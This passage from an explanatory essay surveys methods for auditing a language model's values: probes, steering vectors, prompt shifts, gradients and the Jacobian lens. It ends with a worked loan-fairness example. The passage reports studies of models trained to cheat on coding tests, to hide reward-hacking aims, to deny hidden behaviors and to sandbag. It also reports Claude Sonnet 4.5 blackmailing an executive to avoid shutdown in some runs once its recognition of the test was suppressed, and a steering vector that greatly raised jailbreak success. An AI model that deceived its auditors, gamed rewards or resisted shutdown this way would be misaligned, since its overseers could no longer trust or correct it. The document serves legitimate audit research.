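For familiar inputs and behavior that shows in the output, sampling the model is the standard other methods have to match. Probes can still be worth using because they take little compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* cites work in which probes detected high-stakes conversations and deceptive intent, often earlier and more efficiently than classifiers that read the text.

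Sampling has an even greater advantage on new inputs, as long as the behavior is open, because the auditor can run the model on them instead of relying on a direction fitted to old ones. An old measurement of a prompt-induced shift has the same limitation as a probe when it is reused on new inputs. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) measures how the log-odds of an answer change when one attribute of a persona changes, and concludes that such effects can be "predictable without being portable".

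Sampling and text classifiers may find nothing if the model hides the behavior or shows it only after a trigger that the auditor doesn't know. In principle, internal measures have their clearest advantage in these cases. The sleeper agent detector shows that they sometimes work, but the sandbagging results show that they can be weak when the kind of concealment is unfamiliar.

The timing of the measurement also matters. A probe at the end of the prompt predicted which task Gemma would choose next, but in Liu's medical questions, a probe at the same point predicted errors that arose during later reasoning barely better than chance. For decisions that depend on long reasoning, an auditor should measure again as the reasoning proceeds. None of the studies discussed here tests whether a score at the start of a long agent task predicts what the model does many steps later.

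None of these studies compares all four methods on one concept. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) is a suitable starting point because it records a judge's trait rating, the projection on the persona vector and the model's decision on the same trials. One of its games is the Dictator Game, in which a player decides how much money to share. A full comparison could collect four scores for generosity before each decision: a probe's reading, the effect of a small push along a steering vector, the effect of adding "be generous" to the prompt, and the gradient of a generosity score with respect to the input embeddings. The model would then play new games without steering or added instructions, and the researcher would check which score best predicts the amount it shares and whether any score predicts it better than a classifier that reads only the rules of the game.

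## What disagreement between the methods tells an audit of values

"The model values fairness" could mean that the model recognizes fair treatment, acts fairly when nobody has mentioned fairness, or acts fairly when asked to. None of these guarantees the others. A con artist recognizes honesty very well but acts dishonestly, and a loan model that ignores applicants' names treats men and women alike without any grasp of fairness.

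Each claim needs its own measurement. An auditor can test recognition with a probe or by asking the model to judge cases, as long as the test includes near misses. To test behavior on request, the auditor should measure the shift that the prompt causes. To test unprompted behavior, the auditor has to sample the model on ordinary tasks that don't name the value, and compare cases that differ only in something that shouldn't matter.

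Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, used such a comparison on models they had trained to be biased. One model favored a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, another favored aggressive treatment for young patients, and a third favored low doses for Asian patients. For each, they measured how often the model chose the biased answer when the case description included the relevant feature and when it didn't. Both rates are needed because a model that often diagnoses arthritis in women may diagnose it just as often in men.

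### Values by default and on request

Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, tested whether a model uses the same internal components to express a value by default as when instructed to. They took ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, including benevolence, power and security. Their models answered real user queries with no system prompt, then again with a system prompt that told them to prioritize a value. In each condition, a judge model separated the replies that expressed the value from those that didn't. For each value, the mean difference between the two groups of replies gave a default vector in the first condition and a prompted vector in the second.

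They steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at strength 4.0, the highest that lowered its score on a general knowledge test by less than five points. The table shows how much each vector raised the value's score in English, averaged over the ten values. To remove the overlap, they subtracted from each vector its projection onto the other.

| Vector | Questionnaire (6-point scale) | Free-form answers (10-point scale) |
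|---|---|---|
| Default | +1.86 | +1.03 |
| Prompted | +2.44 | +1.12 |
| Default, overlap removed | +0.23 | +0.57 |
| Prompted, overlap removed | +1.31 | +0.52 |

On the questionnaire, most of the default vector's effect came from what it shared with the prompted vector, while the prompted vector kept over half of its effect without the overlap. This suggests that instructions add something beyond what the two vectors share. But in free-form answers, both vectors kept about half of their effect without the overlap, so the difference may depend on the test format.

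The difference between a prompted value vector and a default one seems to be partly obedience. When Han and colleagues subtracted each default vector from its prompted counterpart, the ten differences had an average pairwise cosine of 0.476, although they came from different values. Steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along their average raised the success rate of jailbreak prompts on one set of harmful requests from 13.3% to 97.2%. The obedience component may come partly from the method. Under a value prompt, a reply that doesn't express the value also fails to follow the instructions, so the prompted vector partly contrasts obeying with not obeying. A shared component like this could also contribute to the spillover between values that Pan and colleagues found.

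The overlap also appears in individual neurons. Each neuron in a layer's small network adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how active the neuron is. Han and colleagues projected these output vectors onto the plane containing the default and prompted vectors, and kept the neurons with the largest projections. They classified a neuron as shared, default-only or prompted-only if it lay within 30 degrees of the matching axis. Suppose the default vector is $(2, 1)$ and the prompted vector is $(2, -1)$. The shared axis is then $(1, 0)$ and the default-only axis is $(0, 1)$. A neuron at $(5, 2)$ is 22 degrees from the shared axis, so it counts as shared. A neuron at $(1, 2)$ counts as default-only, and one at $(1, 1)$ belongs to no group.

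There were shared, prompted-only and default-only neurons, and amplifying the shared ones often increased value expression the most. According to automated descriptions, shared neurons for security responded to institutional risk and safety, while prompted-only ones responded to words like "warning" and "threat". Default-only neurons for achievement responded to situations, such as personal projects and overcoming setbacks. These descriptions are only suggestive, for the same reasons as the descriptions of sparse autoencoder features.

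The shift that "be fair" produces is therefore partly obedience, which is another reason to compare it with the effect of unrelated instructions.

### From abstract definitions to concrete decisions

A probe trained on general statements about equality is useful to an auditor only if it also works on decisions where nobody uses the word. In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this for ten values in six models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. For each value, they used 800 short passages, half of which discussed the value in general terms. GPT-4o scored every word from 0 to 6 for how strongly it evoked the value, and a linear probe learned to predict these scores from activations.

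The probes also worked on descriptions of events and on reasoning about decisions. One text about curiosity, for example, is a story about children who find a diary in an attic and spend hours deciphering it. In all six models, texts about a value generally scored higher on that value's probe than on the others. This supports the claim that the models recognize when a text is about a value, but it doesn't show whether their behavior would favor or oppose it. The training scores measured relevance, so a story about a grossly unequal inheritance could score as high for equality as one about an equal division.

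Zhang and colleagues also steered the models with the probe directions. Steering changed whether the models judged an event to involve the value and which of two actions they chose, but their judgments of the abstract passages stayed at about 50% on average at every steering strength. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values may work as stable anchors that steering doesn't move.

Floor and ceiling effects would produce the same result. The models judged nearly every abstract passage to be either clearly relevant or clearly irrelevant. If half the passages have a 99% probability of being called relevant and half have 1%, steering that adds 1 to the log-odds of every judgment raises these to 99.6% and 2.7%, and the average rises only from 50% to 51%. The same steering would raise a borderline case from 50% to 73%. Zhang and colleagues had removed the strongly polarized cases from the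 event and decision tests, so those tests contained mostly cases that steering could change. They mention polarization as a reason for the null result. A fair comparison would need equally borderline cases in all three tests. Steering also failed at very high strengths, a problem they left for later work.

### When internals and output differ

The Jacobian lens has revealed signs of misbehavior in models whose output looked normal. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a model that was trained on documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks and then learned to cheat during further training. The researchers gave it 40 ordinary coding requests, including one for a credit-card number validator. The lens listed "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of the model's reply. For a normally trained model, it listed words like "code" and "request".

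These words also appeared in an earlier version of the model, which had read the documents but had not yet gone through the training in which it learned to cheat. The lens may therefore have detected knowledge about cheating as well as an inclination to cheat.

Another model had learned to exploit supposed biases in the systems that score replies during training, and to hide this aim from users. The lens listed "reward" and "bias" even when a user asked the model to multiply 17 by 23. It listed neither word for a comparison model without the hidden aim, and the logit lens didn't list them for the model that had it.

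Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a similar gap without any planted misbehavior. The researchers asked it to choose between outcomes such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then forced its reply to begin with the option it had not chosen. The word "BUT" ranked high in the lens, yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the forced option. Someone who read only that reply would get the model's preference wrong. But the researchers had learned the preference by asking the model to choose, so a better behavioral test would also have revealed it.

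In one test scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an executive, but it never attempted to in 180 runs. When the researchers removed the lens directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", the share of runs in which it said the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. It still declined in most runs, often for ethical reasons, but its good behavior depended partly on recognizing the test. An auditor who measures default behavior in an obviously artificial scenario may therefore overestimate how well the model behaves in real use.

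An unremarkable list from the lens doesn't rule out problems with a model's values. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) estimates that the patterns the lens can read make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, and warns that well-practiced misbehavior might not pass through them.

### Auditing with and without access to internals

These are cases where the lens worked, so they don't show whether an auditor with access to internals does better overall. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared tools on 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviors and to deny it. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with each model and use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the behavior, and a run succeeded if any guess was right.

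With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools did not use the target's internals. They used a helper model to write many varied prompts that had the target continue raw text (58.0% success), write the user's side of a conversation (53.2%), or begin its reply with given words (51.6%). Without the helper model, these techniques were no better than chat alone.

Tools that used the model's internals helped mainly on the easiest targets, which had learned their behavior from documents and had weaker training against confessing. On those, five such tools averaged 46.9% success, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models with stronger training against confessing, they did 3.5 to 3.8 points worse than chat alone. Steering the target toward honesty was the most harmful tool, with 22.3% success overall, because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't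 have and the investigator followed these false leads. Some failures were the investigator's, as when sparse autoencoder features pointed to competitive programming in a model that cheated on coding tests, but the investigator didn't work out what the behavior was.

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, reduced the investigator's role by setting a narrower task. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule based on one to four of ten listed facts. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with a tool's output, and had to predict other decisions. Some models had learned to explain their true rule, some to explain a false one, and some to give no explanation.

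| Evidence besides the ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Input-embedding gradient | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching, a modified gradient method | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |

Asking the model worked best when its explanations were true, but was worse than using no tool when they were false. The gradient methods helped in all three conditions, though only by a few points. Zhong and colleagues found that whether a fact was part of the rule explained an additional 19% of the variance in the gradient scores and 56% for relevance patching, but only 2% for the logit lens. Nearly half the variance in the logit lens scores depended on which fact was being scored. An auditor who wants to know whether a loan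 decision depends on the applicant's sex should therefore consider the gradient, even though it looked useless in AxBench's detection test.

Results like these depend on how researchers built the test models. Wang and colleagues found that *Pando*'s training had damaged the models' general writing and reasoning. When they retrained 80 of the models by another method, the logit lens improved most in those whose general abilities recovered most. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared one-billion-parameter models that had learned the same harmless quirks in different ways and showed them about equally often. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in models trained on it directly, but 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it by imitating another model's replies. The best results also generally required comparing the model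 with a version without the quirk, which an auditor of a commercial model may not have. Failing to find a value or a bias in the activations is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't have it.

### Four patterns of disagreement

When methods disagree, the pattern helps an auditor decide what to test next.

| Pattern | Likely causes | Conclusion allowed | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable but not steerable | The probe uses a correlate or a direction that later layers ignore; the push is too weak or at the wrong layer; the behavior is already at its ceiling | The information is available at this layer, but its role in behavior is unknown | Steer borderline cases with the mean difference, in both directions, and report the side effects |
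| Steerable but barely readable | Irrelevant variation swamps the projection; the value hardly varies in the test examples; the push creates a state the model never reaches by itself | The model can produce the behavior, but the vector is a poor monitor | Train a probe on the same examples, and compare the push with the normal range of projections |
| Prompted but not default | Obedience or role-play; the model applies the value only when someone raises it | The model can act on the value when asked | Try unrelated instructions, then matched cases that don't mention the value |
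| Projection high but trait absent | The vector captures a style or a neighboring trait, as with evil and dread; the text mentions the value without acting on it | The text resembles the examples behind the vector | Score text that has the style without the trait, and the trait without the style |

A single audit can turn up several of these patterns.

### A worked audit of fairness

All the numbers in this example are invented. A bank's assistant recommends approving or rejecting loans, and its system prompt tells it to judge applicants on their finances. The auditor takes fairness to mean only that an applicant's sex should not change the recommendation.

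The auditor trains a probe to detect descriptions of loan decisions that treat equally qualified men and women differently. The probe has an AUROC of 0.96 on new descriptions. On a harder set, which includes harsh decisions that treat men and women equally and lenient decisions that don't, its AUROC is 0.88, compared with 0.61 for a classifier that counts words. So the model encodes the distinction, at least for text like this.

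**Default behavior.** The auditor writes 1,000 applications in two versions that differ only in whether the name is a man's or a woman's. The model approves both versions of 500 applications and neither version of 360. It approves only the man's version of 110 and only the woman's version of 30. Men therefore have an approval rate of 61% and women 53%, a gap of 8 points. The standard error for matched pairs is

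$$\frac{\sqrt{110 + 30 - (110 - 30)^2/1000}}{1000} \approx 0.012,$$

which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 5.7 to 10.3 points. The model recognizes unequal treatment and treats applicants unequally anyway.

Six wordings of "be fair" reduce the gap to an average of 2 points, while "be thorough" leaves it at 7. The model therefore acts fairly when prompted but not by default, and the "be thorough" result shows that adding just any instruction isn't enough to reduce the gap.

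Steering with the probe's direction leaves the gap at 8 points, so the auditor can read fairness along that direction but can't steer it. The auditor then computes the mean difference between activations with and without "be fair". Adding this vector cuts the gap to 3 points, but it also raises the share of replies that follow an unrelated formatting rule from 70% to 90%. When the auditor removes the part that this vector shares with vectors for other instructions, the formatting figure falls back to 71% and the gap widens to 7 points. Most of the vector's effect on the gap probably came from making the model follow its system prompt more closely, since that prompt already told it to consider only finances.

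The auditor considers using the same mean difference as a monitor. Explanations for the 110 pairs that favored the man have an average projection of 1.9 onto it, compared with 2.0 for all the others. The projection responds to language that assures the applicant of equal consideration, and almost all the explanations contain such language, so the monitor would miss the pairs that favored the man.

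The auditor computes the gradient of the gap between the "approve" and "reject" logits with respect to the input embeddings. Of the ten items in an application, the name has the third-largest gradient, after income and debt. With "be fair" in the prompt, the name falls to eighth. This agrees with the matched pairs and suggests that the instruction makes the model less sensitive to the name.

The auditor can report that the model recognizes unequal treatment, favors men by about 8 points by default, and mostly stops favoring them when asked to be fair. Reporting only that "the model values fairness" would hide the finding that matters most to the bank. The auditor still needs to swap the names in real applications and measure the gap again, because the model may have recognized the 1,000 tidy applications as an evaluation.

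### Measurement error or no single concept

An auditor can treat disagreement between methods as error and try to reduce it with more examples, more wordings and better-chosen layers, or take it as evidence that the model has no single concept matching the auditor's term. Repeating the measurements helps the auditor decide, because it shows how much disagreement to expect from noise alone.

Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, provide suitable data. They computed the axis from Lu and colleagues' work, which runs from role-play to a model's ordinary assistant persona, separately in 31 languages. Two English runs had a cosine of 0.969 and two Swahili runs had 0.886, but the English and Swahili axes had a cosine of only 0.378. If each run gives the true direction plus independent noise, then

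$$\cos_{\text{measured}} \approx \cos_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{0.969 \times 0.886} \approx 0.93 \times \cos_{\text{true}} .$$

Identical directions would therefore give a measured cosine of about 0.93, and the measured value implies a true cosine of about 0.41. Random noise explains very little of the difference. But repeating the measurement can't reveal an error that affects both runs, such as a poor translation.

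Even so, the axes have much in common. When Yoo and colleagues used the Jacobian lens to break each axis into words, the first word was "recommendations" or "policies" in 26 languages. Steering away from the assistant persona along a language's own axis made the model give harmful help only 2.1 percentage points more often than steering along the English axis. Since steering along very different directions has similar effects, whether the model has one assistant persona depends on whether the persona is defined by its representation or by the model's behavior.

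A disagreement that persists when measured again can still be an error. Noël's directions for test awareness were almost identical when the wording stayed the same and far apart when it changed, but it makes more sense to average over wordings than to conclude that the model has a separate concept of testing for each one. The case for separate concepts is stronger when the parts have different effects, as when the difference between Han and colleagues' prompted and default vectors increased obedience. It is also stronger when a measurement fails in a new setting but a refitted one works, as with the preference probes after fine-tuning.

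Sometimes the methods disagree because the word is ambiguous. People use "fair" both for equal shares and for shares in proportion to work, and a model trained on their writing may represent both. An auditor can test for this by splitting the label and repeating every measurement for each meaning. If the methods then agree, the original label was too broad. If they still disagree by more than noise and wording can explain, the auditor should report the separate behaviors instead of "fairness".
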